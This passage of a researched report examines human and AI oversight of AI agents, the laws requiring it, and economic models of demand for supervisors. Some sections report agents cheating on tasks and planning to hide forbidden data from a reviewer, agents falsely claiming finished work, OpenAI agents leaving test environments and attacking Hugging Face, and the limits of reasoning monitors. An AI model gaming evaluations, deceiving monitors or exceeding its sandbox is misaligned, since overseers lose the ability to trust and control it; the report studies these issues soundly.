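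The 28 researchers neither set the problems nor judged the results. Chen and colleagues chose the tests, and approved each one only after manually inspecting about 25 examples and 25 answers. AI systems did much of the judging by grading many of the answers, holding simulated conversations with the finished models and inspecting the agents' code for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and inspected the code, so the inspector could share the agents' blind spots.

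Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to failures that nobody knows how to measure. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their check for lost abilities detects only a collapse. The corrected models passed it even though they became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them.

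In an early test of nested oversight, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Such audits can miss a great deal. In its review of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found.

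### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can read that reasoning as well as the finished work. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' records, including this reasoning, and it found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same training hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, an agent planned how to disguise forbidden training data from the reviewer. The researchers did not report any of these attempts as a winning method.

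An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan to fool the reviewer, but reasoning that looks innocent proves little, because it is only the agent's own account. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning, but it warns that this might not be true of future models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

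### What people still have to judge

AI systems are already better than ordinary human reviewers at blocking blatantly dangerous commands and checking routine facts. They can also read far more logs than people can and try hundreds of fixes for a problem that somebody has defined.

The best AI judges sometimes rate ordinary answers as well as people do. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measures agreement with human raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best AI judge scored 0.620 on one set of answers, compared with 0.562 for people. On another set, the AI judge scored 0.753, compared with 0.920 for people.

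In nearly all of these tests, someone had already established the right answer, or at least how to score an answer. Human judgement is hardest to replace where no one has done this. Someone has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, whether a benchmark measures it, and whether the AI system's confidence in its verdicts is justified. People may make these decisions badly, as the debate experiment suggests, but an AI system's own verdicts can't show that the system would do better.

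At the shop, the engineer could reasonably leave the approval of routine commands and the first review of each change to AI systems. She would still have to decide that a customer must never pay twice, make sure the tests cover a late reply from the bank, and regularly check a random sample of the changes that every AI reviewer had approved.

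## What must human supervisors do by law, and who answers for mistakes?

The engineer at the online shop decides for herself how closely to check her agent's code, because the main AI laws don't require anyone to check it. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws, but it requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, which include AI built into certain products covered by EU safety law and AI used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. If the shop bought an AI system to rank job applicants, somebody would have to oversee it, but an agent that edits payment software probably doesn't count as high-risk.

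### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The Act divides the duty between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A recruiter at the shop must be able to understand what the ranking system can and can't do well enough to notice when it malfunctions, interpret its scores correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard or reverse a score, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar. The provider has to make this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room to argue about how much is enough.

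The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must choose an overseer with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the current text, confirms that the 2026 amendments didn't change the wording on competence.

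As written, these duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective supervisor needs, including the power to act and knowledge of the system. They do less to keep the supervisor attentive. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to help the recruiter stay aware of the bias, perhaps with an on-screen warning, but can't stop her manager from giving her 300 applications a day.

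The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably among the main uses.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 in the listed fields, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products.

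Even then, the rules may fit AI agents poorly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act rests on the unstated assumptions that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each human actor has a clear role. They describe an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. It lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Article 14 probably wouldn't require a human overseer for an agent like this, because selling snacks is hardly a high-risk use. That seems reasonable for a vending machine, but the shop's payments agent also falls outside Article 14 and can do far more damage.

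### When a score becomes a decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

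Regulators don't accept that a company can get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "confirm". According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, they expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts, and a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving hers. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the woman would have had little protection, because Article 22 would not have covered the agency that knew how the score worked.

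The judgment makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. If the shop's recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 60, the score has in effect made the decision. It is less clear whether the rule applies if she reads every application and still agrees with the system 98 per cent of the time, because she may be deferring to it or the scores may be good. A court would need to know how she reaches her decisions as well as how often she reverses the system.

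### California's human check

From 1 July 2027, California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) will ban employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, lets an employer rely primarily on such a system if a human reviewer corroborates the decision. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A worker fired this way must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result.

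The corroboration may be weak. A reviewer can consult personnel files or interview witnesses, but can also rely on the data the system used. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer for low output because a faulty scanner missed a third of her parcels. A reviewer who checks the same scanner log will find that it supports the recommendation. An earlier version of the bill, as described in an analysis for the California Legislature, called for an "independent investigation", which might have uncovered the fault. The final law doesn't require one, or any particular competence or training for the reviewer.

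Legislators also removed workers' right to sue from the bill, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* show, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the law is narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors.

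One provision does favour workers. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the law doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over the phrase. California also treats heavy reliance more leniently than the EU. It lets an employer rely heavily on a score if somebody corroborates it, whereas under the SCHUFA judgment such reliance can bring the score under the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions.

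### Can a law require what people can't do?

The legal scholar Ben Green made the best-known objection to such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems by making them look safer than they are.

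Imagine a city wants to buy a system that flags welfare claims as possible fraud. Critics say it accuses innocent people, and the city replies that a caseworker will make every final decision. If the caseworker can't tell correct flags from false ones, the false accusations will continue, but the critics will have lost their best argument. The city might never have bought the system without the caseworker. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes Article 14 for relying on human oversight although "there is no evidence that it actually works".

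That last claim goes too far. Skilled reviewers in the experiments on AI-written code caught over half of the hidden faults, so oversight sometimes works. But Green's objection still holds wherever lawmakers assume that oversight works and nobody checks whether it does.

The AI Act partly addresses this concern because it doesn't let a human overseer replace other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that high-risk systems must also meet requirements on risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those requirements are met. A provider therefore can't legally excuse an inaccurate system by pointing to the person who watches it. The concern still applies to California's law, which has no accuracy requirement for the systems it covers.

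People may also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who has been refused a loan can explain her circumstances to a person who can change the outcome, which is part of what the GDPR protects. This is a good reason to keep a right of appeal, but the person who hears the appeal may still miss the system's mistakes.

A more ambitious reply is to make organisations prove that their overseers can do the job. *The oversight paradox* argues that the law should demand "a demonstrated ability to override the system", not just the presence of a reviewer. A regulator could test this by planting errors. If it planted 20 and required a reviewer to find at least 15, it could be fairly sure that anyone who passed catches more than half of the system's mistakes, since someone who catches exactly half would do that well only about 2 per cent of the time. The regulator would also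 have to count false alarms.

Such tests would be expensive to do well. A reviewer who really catches 60 per cent of errors would pass that test only about one time in eight, so a fair test needs many more planted errors. The organisation would also have to repeat it whenever the system changed much. A reviewer who passes has shown that she can override the system, but she may still not do so when she is busy and her manager wants the queue cleared.

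Green's own proposal puts the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. This answers his objection better than testing individual reviewers, because an agency that couldn't find anyone able to oversee the system would have to give it up. This would delay adoption, and some useful systems might never get approval.

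### The nearest person takes the blame

A weak supervisor may also be a convenient person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

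In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also faulted Uber, partly for doing too little about its drivers' complacency.

The driver was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job. Elish's concept can still apply to someone partly at fault, as long as her share of the blame is much larger than her share of the control. The shop's engineer could end up in the same position. If the agent's retry code charges customers twice, the approval log will contain her name, but no record that she had 20 changes to review that day or that nobody had told her how the bank responds after a timeout.

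The AI Act provides some protection against this because its duties fall on companies. A deployer that appoints an overseer without training or authority breaches Article 26. The breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the employer can still discipline the overseer, and the Act doesn't provide compensation, so a customer who had paid twice would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

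Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who oversees a system and how they can intervene. If a company filled it in honestly before an accident, an investigator could compare each person's responsibilities with their powers. The comparison is harder when several companies are involved, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the problem of "many hands". One company may supply the model, another may build the agent and a third may use it, and each knows things that the others don't. Each can plausibly blame another, but the engineer who clicked "approve" can't pass the blame further down.

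### Supervising the developers

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that no customer could have supervised, so for failures like that, the developers need supervision.

Most laws on advanced AI still rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says this is generally true of laws in California and New York, and of parts of the EU's AI Act. Illinois has gone further and is the first US state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits aren't compulsory until 1 January 2028.

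The legislative summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on whether auditors judge the safety measures or only check that a company followed its own plan, since a company could fully follow a weak plan.

An annual audit would also be a poor way to catch an attack that lasts three days. Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer and have continuing access to its systems, might do better. They could have seen OpenAI's agents leaving their test environments weeks before the attack. They would still need the authority to stop a test, or at least to warn somebody outside the company, and they might become less independent as they got used to working alongside the staff. Anthropic committed to taking in such evaluators in September 2026 and OpenAI's chief executive,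 Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI, but no law requires either company to keep its promise.

The US federal government has also relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary.

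On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of supervision. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the whole arrangement. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

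CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board committees is looser, since the companies "will aim to" have them meet by that date.

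### Which rules create work?

A rule creates supervisory jobs only if an employer can't satisfy it with a few clicks from someone already on the payroll.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to do the work | Would a nominal reviewer be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now | Someone who can weigh the data and overrule the decision | No, but a nominal one is hard to detect |
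| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but not yet applicable | A trained overseer with authority and support | No, if regulators check competence |
| California SB 947 | Law, but not yet in effect | Any human who can corroborate the decision | Often yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors | No, though an audit could be shallow |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with the first deadlines at the end of December | An internal team, an outside auditor and board members | Possibly, as companies set their own standards |

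Small differences in a law's wording can greatly change how much work it requires. Suppose a large Californian employer makes 500 disciplinary decisions a year that rely primarily on an automated system. If a reviewer spends ten minutes comparing each decision with the system's own data, the reviews take 83 hours a year, or about two weeks for one person. If the law instead required a four-hour independent investigation of each decision, the work would take 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time job.

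Rules that require a qualified person do more for skilled workers. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes California's AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. A hospital can't meet that requirement by using a clerk, but it could still ask each doctor to approve many more AI-written assessments a day, because a rule about who must decide doesn't by itself limit how fast they decide.

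The AI Act lies somewhere in between. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody explains who the overseer should be, and observes that many companies use an existing employee. For the shop, that would mean a recruiter with some extra training and a new duty in her job description. This would count as a new job only if the shop gave her so much time for reviews that it had to hire someone else to do the rest of her work.

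Auditing developers is skilled work that calls for outsiders, but there are few developers to audit. If each of the accord's six signatories needed 50 full-time auditors, auditing them would take 300 people.

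## Should supervision create lasting demand for skilled workers?

If auditing the largest AI developers would employ only a few hundred people, most skilled supervisors will have to find work in ordinary businesses willing to pay for review. The amount of this work will depend on how much AI lowers the price of the underlying tasks, how many more of them customers then buy, and how much human time each task still takes.

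### How far demand has to grow

Suppose a task takes an engineer 10 hours at $100 an hour, so it costs $1,000. Now suppose an AI system does the work and the engineer reviews it for one hour. If her time is the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to $100. Each task now takes her a tenth as long, so her total hours stay the same only if customers buy ten times as many tasks.

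Economists call the strength of this response the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is constant at *e*, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies sales by 10 to the power *e*. Total hours of work stay the same when *e* is 1 and grow when it is higher. When *e* is 0.5, customers buy only 3.2 times as much, and about two-thirds of the hours disappear. Elasticity varies widely between kinds of work. If software fell to a tenth of its price, the online shop might order features it had put off for years, but it needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap accounting becomes.

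Computing costs raise the elasticity needed to keep the engineer's hours constant. If the AI system uses $50 of computing per task, the price falls to $150, a drop by a factor of 6.7 instead of 10. Sales still have to rise tenfold, which now requires an elasticity of 1.21 (the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of 6.7). With $300 of computing per task, the required elasticity is 2.5. If the company keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and customers have no reason to buy more.

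Computing costs also limit how long the growth can last. The next table assumes $50 of computing per task and an elasticity of 2, which is generous to the engineer.

| Human time per task | Price | Tasks sold, for each one sold before AI | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours (no AI) | $1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 hour | $150 | 44 | 44 |
| 30 minutes | $100 | 100 | 50 |
| 6 minutes | $60 | 278 | 28 |
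| 36 seconds | $51 | 384 | 4 |

At first, cheaper work attracts so many customers that human hours rise fivefold. But once computing makes up most of the price, faster review barely lowers it, so sales no longer grow fast enough to offset the time saved, and the hours fall. Cheaper computing would postpone the fall. Several years of growth in supervisory work would therefore be weak evidence that the work will last.

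### Experts who handle the exceptions

In that example, a person reviews every task. In many organisations, junior staff instead do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to an expert. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this arrangement, known as a knowledge hierarchy, in a paper published in 2000. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to his model.

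In their version, *z* is the share of problems that a worker can solve alone, and *h* is the time an expert spends on each referral, measured against the time a worker spends on a whole project. An expert with *n* workers receives *n*(1 − *z*) referrals, so her time is full when *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1. Her span of control is therefore

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*)).

If workers solve 60 per cent of problems and refer the rest to an expert, and a referral takes half as long as a project, the expert can support 5 workers. If they solve 95 per cent, she can support 40, so the same amount of work needs one-eighth as many experts. At 99 per cent, she can support 200. When workers already solve nearly all problems, small improvements therefore eliminate a large share of the remaining expert jobs, unless the amount of work grows just as fast.

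The formula assumes that workers know when they are stuck and ask for help. AI agents do this less reliably. Ryan Greenblatt found them claiming to have finished work that they clearly hadn't. If the expert also has to check every finished piece, which takes *c* units of her time per piece, her span becomes 1 / (*c* + *h*(1 − *z*)). With *c* at 0.1, the improvement from 60 to 95 per cent raises the span from 3.3 to only 8, and it can never exceed 10 however good the agents get. The number of supervisors may therefore depend more on whether someone has to check successful work than on how often agents fail.

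### Basic and advanced AI

The AI agents in Ide and Talamàs's model all have the same knowledge. Companies can run them as workers, as experts who advise others, or on their own. The model assumes that computing is plentiful compared with human time, and that there are always more projects worth doing than people and machines can take on.

"Basic" AI knows as much as someone who was a junior worker before AI arrived. It does routine work cheaply, and because these AI workers need expert advice, people move up into expert roles. "Advanced" AI knows as much as someone who was an expert before AI arrived. It gives advice cheaply, so the least knowledgeable experts go back to routine work.

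One of the paper's illustrative cases shows how large these shifts could be. In it, a referral takes half as long as a project, and people's knowledge is spread evenly from none to complete. The paper's formulas then give the following figures, with pay in units of one successful project.

| | Before AI | Basic AI (solves 42.5% of problems) | Advanced AI (solves 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people in expert roles | 24% | 47% | 15% |
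| Share of people supervising AI workers | None | 30% | 5% |
| Pay of someone who can solve no problems alone | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Pay of someone who can solve half | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Pay of someone who can solve 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| Pay of someone who can solve all | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In Nina Panickssery's forecast, the typical skilled supervisor can solve 85 per cent of problems. Basic AI raises this supervisor's pay by nearly half, because she can apply her knowledge to the output of several cheap AI workers. Once AI can solve as many problems as she can, she earns less than she did before AI existed. The paper proves more generally that anyone whose knowledge exactly matches the AI system's always loses. Only people who know more than advanced AI keep their gains, and they lose too once AI can solve every problem.

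People with little knowledge do worse under basic AI, partly because the best experts stop helping them and supervise machines instead. In this case, someone who can't solve any problems alone used to get help from an expert who could solve 76 per cent of them. Under basic AI, the expert who helps them can solve only 53 per cent. Ide and Talamàs point to a study of investment banks in which junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the two groups had once shared.

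Workers' total pay rises in the model, but this result depends on the assumption that worthwhile projects never run out. In an extension where computing power outgrows the supply of projects, everyone who knows less than the AI system becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems it can't solve.

The paper also covers AI that may only advise people, perhaps because a regulator forbids it to act alone. The least knowledgeable workers do best under this arrangement because they get cheap advice without competition from AI for their jobs. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI, and the most knowledgeable workers earn less because they have no AI workers to supervise. A rule against autonomous AI would therefore keep people in charge of the work but eliminate the well-paid job of supervising agents.

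This model unrealistically puts all knowledge on a single scale, so an expert can solve everything a less knowledgeable AI system can. Real systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) allow for this and find that better AI can make human time more valuable even as it leaves people fewer problems to solve.

Suppose an AI system fails on 40 of every 100 problems and passes them to people, who can solve 20. An improved system solves 15 of the problems that neither it nor people could solve before, and 5 that people used to solve. It now passes on 20 problems, of which people can solve 15. Their success rate rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and in the model their pay rises with it. But the same 100 problems now take half as much human time, so people stay fully employed only if the number of problems doubles. The gain in pay disappears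 if people can build on what the AI system got partly right. They could then have solved the 15 harder problems with its help, so an improvement that lets it solve them alone only takes work away from people.

### When somebody has to check the answers

Both of these models leave out confident mistakes. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) focuses on them. It keeps the company's output fixed, so its results show how AI changes staffing when demand doesn't grow.

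In one arrangement, AI does the easier tasks, and junior workers check all of its output and redo what it got wrong. If AI does a share *r* of the tasks, the junior time needed per task is

(1 − *r*) + *r*(checking time + error rate × redoing time),

where doing a task by hand takes 1. In one of the paper's examples, checking takes 0.4 and redoing takes 0.8. With an error rate of 20 per cent, each automated task still uses 0.56 of the time it would take by hand. Automating 40 per cent of the tasks therefore saves only 18 per cent of junior time.

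Workers can check only what they understand, so the company hires fewer juniors but expects them to know more. They then refer fewer problems to experts. The paper's values, with the same error rate, give these staffing levels for work that once needed 100 juniors:

| Tasks that AI does | Juniors | Experts | Juniors per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 82 | 25 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 65 | 10 | 6.5 |

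Xu and colleagues report that the span of control shrinks slightly before it grows in every arrangement they study. They conclude that demand for senior staff may hold steady or even rise in the early stages. In this arrangement, though, the company needs fewer experts from the start, and the span shrinks only because the number of juniors falls a little faster than the number of experts.

Demand for experts does rise in another arrangement, in which AI answers juniors' questions and experts check the work that follows. Because help is now easier to get, the company hires juniors who know less, so they need help more often and the experts have more to check. With another set of the paper's values and the same error rate, the number of experts per 100 juniors rises from 28 to 45 when the company adopts AI, then falls to 32 once AI can answer questions on 90 per cent of the range of problems.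 Any further fall depends on the system's reliability. If AI covers nearly all problems but still makes mistakes 20 per cent of the time, the company needs about 29 experts per 100 juniors, slightly more than before it adopted AI. If the error rate is 5 per cent, it needs 25.

The conclusion that unreliable AI can keep experts employed depends on two strong assumptions: the company makes people check all of the AI system's work, and they catch every mistake. Xu and colleagues justify the first by the severe losses a mistake could cause. In practice, many Claude Code users switched off permission checks, and participants in the Python experiment missed most of the silent defects. A company that learns how little its reviewers catch may train them better or stop paying for review.

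### When work is cheap and checking is expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the most ambitious case for the value of supervisors in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to do, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource.

Their model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

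expert's wage × time until a mistake shows / expert's experience.

A programming error may show within milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to show, and the expert who approved it remains answerable throughout. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often predict the outcome, but it also raises her wage. If one expert has twice the experience of another and earns three times as much, her checks cost 50 per cent more.

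A company automates a task if AI can do it for less than the human wage, and verifies the result if verification costs less than the company is willing to spend. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The examples and percentages below are invented for the online shop.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: changing the colour of a button (30% of tasks) | Runaway risk zone: code for bank responses that occur once a year (30%) |
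| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: packing fragile orders (20%) | Pure tacit zone: deciding what the shop should sell in five years (20%) |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. In the shop, the gap is 60 minus 50, or 10 percentage points. This understates the danger, because 30 per cent of tasks are in the runaway risk zone, and Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this zone drives the risk.

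One argument is that the range of work AI can do but people struggle to check will grow, because computing power can increase much faster than human experience. Companies will use AI for this work anyway, since they keep the savings while other people bear part of the losses. Supervisors could therefore be most useful in the work where companies won't pay for them. Stricter liability or compulsory insurance would make companies willing to spend more on checks, so the number of supervisory jobs is partly a political choice.

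Experts also face what the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse", in which their checking helps train their replacements. Each time the shop's engineer corrects an agent's code, she leaves a record of the mistake and the right answer. If she corrects 20 changes a day, the shop has about 5,000 examples after a year. Once she writes a test that catches a missing payment identifier, it protects every later customer, and nobody has to pay her to look for that fault again. She gains little by refusing to share what she knows, because other experts usually know it too and can sell it.

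### Is checking always human, and is unchecked work worthless?

The argument depends on verification continuing to require human time. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI can check AI at a cost that falls towards zero, but they assume that blind spots shared by the two systems make agents drift from human intentions much faster. Shared blind spots are real, but the size of this effect is an assumption. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, adding a person to the AI checker raised the share of commands caught by only about half a percentage point. If that result held for subtler faults, the human bottleneck would be much smaller than in Catalini and colleagues' model.

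Part of the conclusion also comes from how the model defines verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer turns it into an automatic test, it counts as ordinary execution, which machines can do. Only the checks that still need humans remain under verification, and these could be extremely valuable and still employ very few people.

The model also assumes that agents' work adds to useful output only if people can verify it, so even a perfectly aligned agent's unchecked work counts for nothing. This is too strict for much ordinary work. Suppose an agent's change is worth $100 to the shop if it is right, and has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would cost $500. Unchecked, the change is still worth $70 on average. If the fault would cost $5,000, the change would lose $155 on average. The assumption therefore exaggerates the demand for checking when mistakes cost little.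 When they cost a lot, unchecked work can do more harm than good, which the model handles separately by treating misaligned and unverified work as a drain on the economy.

The paper's graphs use illustrative values, not estimates from data. The model can help explain why checking might become scarce, but we can't use it to estimate whether a country would need ten thousand verifiers or ten million.

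### Numbers, pay and winners

| Model | Number of supervisors | Their pay | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ide and Talamàs, autonomous AI | Rises with basic AI, falls with advanced AI | Rises while they know more than AI, falls when it matches them | The most knowledgeable, owners of computing power and, if AI is good enough, the least knowledgeable |
| Xu and colleagues | Falls if AI does junior work; rises and then falls if AI advises juniors | Follows a fixed scale based on knowledge, so scarcity has no effect | Better-qualified applicants for junior jobs in the first case, less-qualified ones in the second |
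| Catalini and colleagues | Limited by the supply of experienced people and by what companies will spend on checks | High while checking is scarce, falling for each kind of check that becomes automatic | Experienced verifiers, companies with trusted data, and firms that can insure AI's work |

In all the models, skilled supervisors can do well for a time, but being skilled today does not guarantee good pay later. Later pay depends on whether supervisors remain more skilled than the AI system, which becomes harder as the system learns from their corrections.

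A steady supply of new problems could still make the demand last. Suppose each year brings 60 new kinds of fault that only the shop's engineer can recognise, and the shop automates checks for a quarter of all outstanding kinds. The number that still need her settles at 240, because a quarter of 240 is 60, which matches the number arriving each year. If the shop automates three-quarters each year, the number settles at 80. She keeps some work either way, but the shop may no longer need her full time. If new kinds of fault stop arriving, even slow automation eventually leaves her with nothing to check.

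New banks, new laws and new forms of fraud will probably keep producing unfamiliar faults for a long time. But each new AI model may also recognise more of them the first time they occur, which would reduce the 60. An engineer who is valued for knowing the common faults of one payment system is therefore in a weaker position than one who can diagnose faults in a system nobody has seen before.

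## What has happened to white-collar employment so far?

If companies need people to supervise AI, job prospects and pay should hold steady or rise for engineers who can diagnose unfamiliar faults, especially in the occupations that AI affects most. We would also expect companies to be spending more hours on review and advertising for people who can direct and check AI systems.

Senior employment is the weakest of these signs, because a company that stops hiring beginners and keeps everyone else will have a more senior workforce even if nobody there supervises an AI system. Hours spent on review and the wording of job advertisements would be better evidence, but far fewer researchers have studied them.

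### The gap at the start of careers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most closely watched figures. It uses records from the US payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people between January 2021 and June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could take over.

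In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups, according to the study's August 2026 update. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. It opened mainly because companies hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

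Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 41 to 49, employment grew about 3 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Among those aged 50 and over, it grew about 1 point less. Chance could explain either difference. The lack of a clear rise or fall would fit experienced people having swapped some of their own work for checking an AI system's work, but it would also fit AI having barely affected their jobs.

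Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's classification of conversations with its Claude models, which separates those where the AI does the task for the user from those where it helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where the AI more often does the task, by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in how common this use is. For people aged 41 to 49, employment was about 2.4 per cent higher for each standard deviation in how common the helping use is. Someone who does a task with Claude's help is partly directing and checking it, so this is some evidence of demand for supervisors. But the effect is small, and the occupations differ in many other ways.

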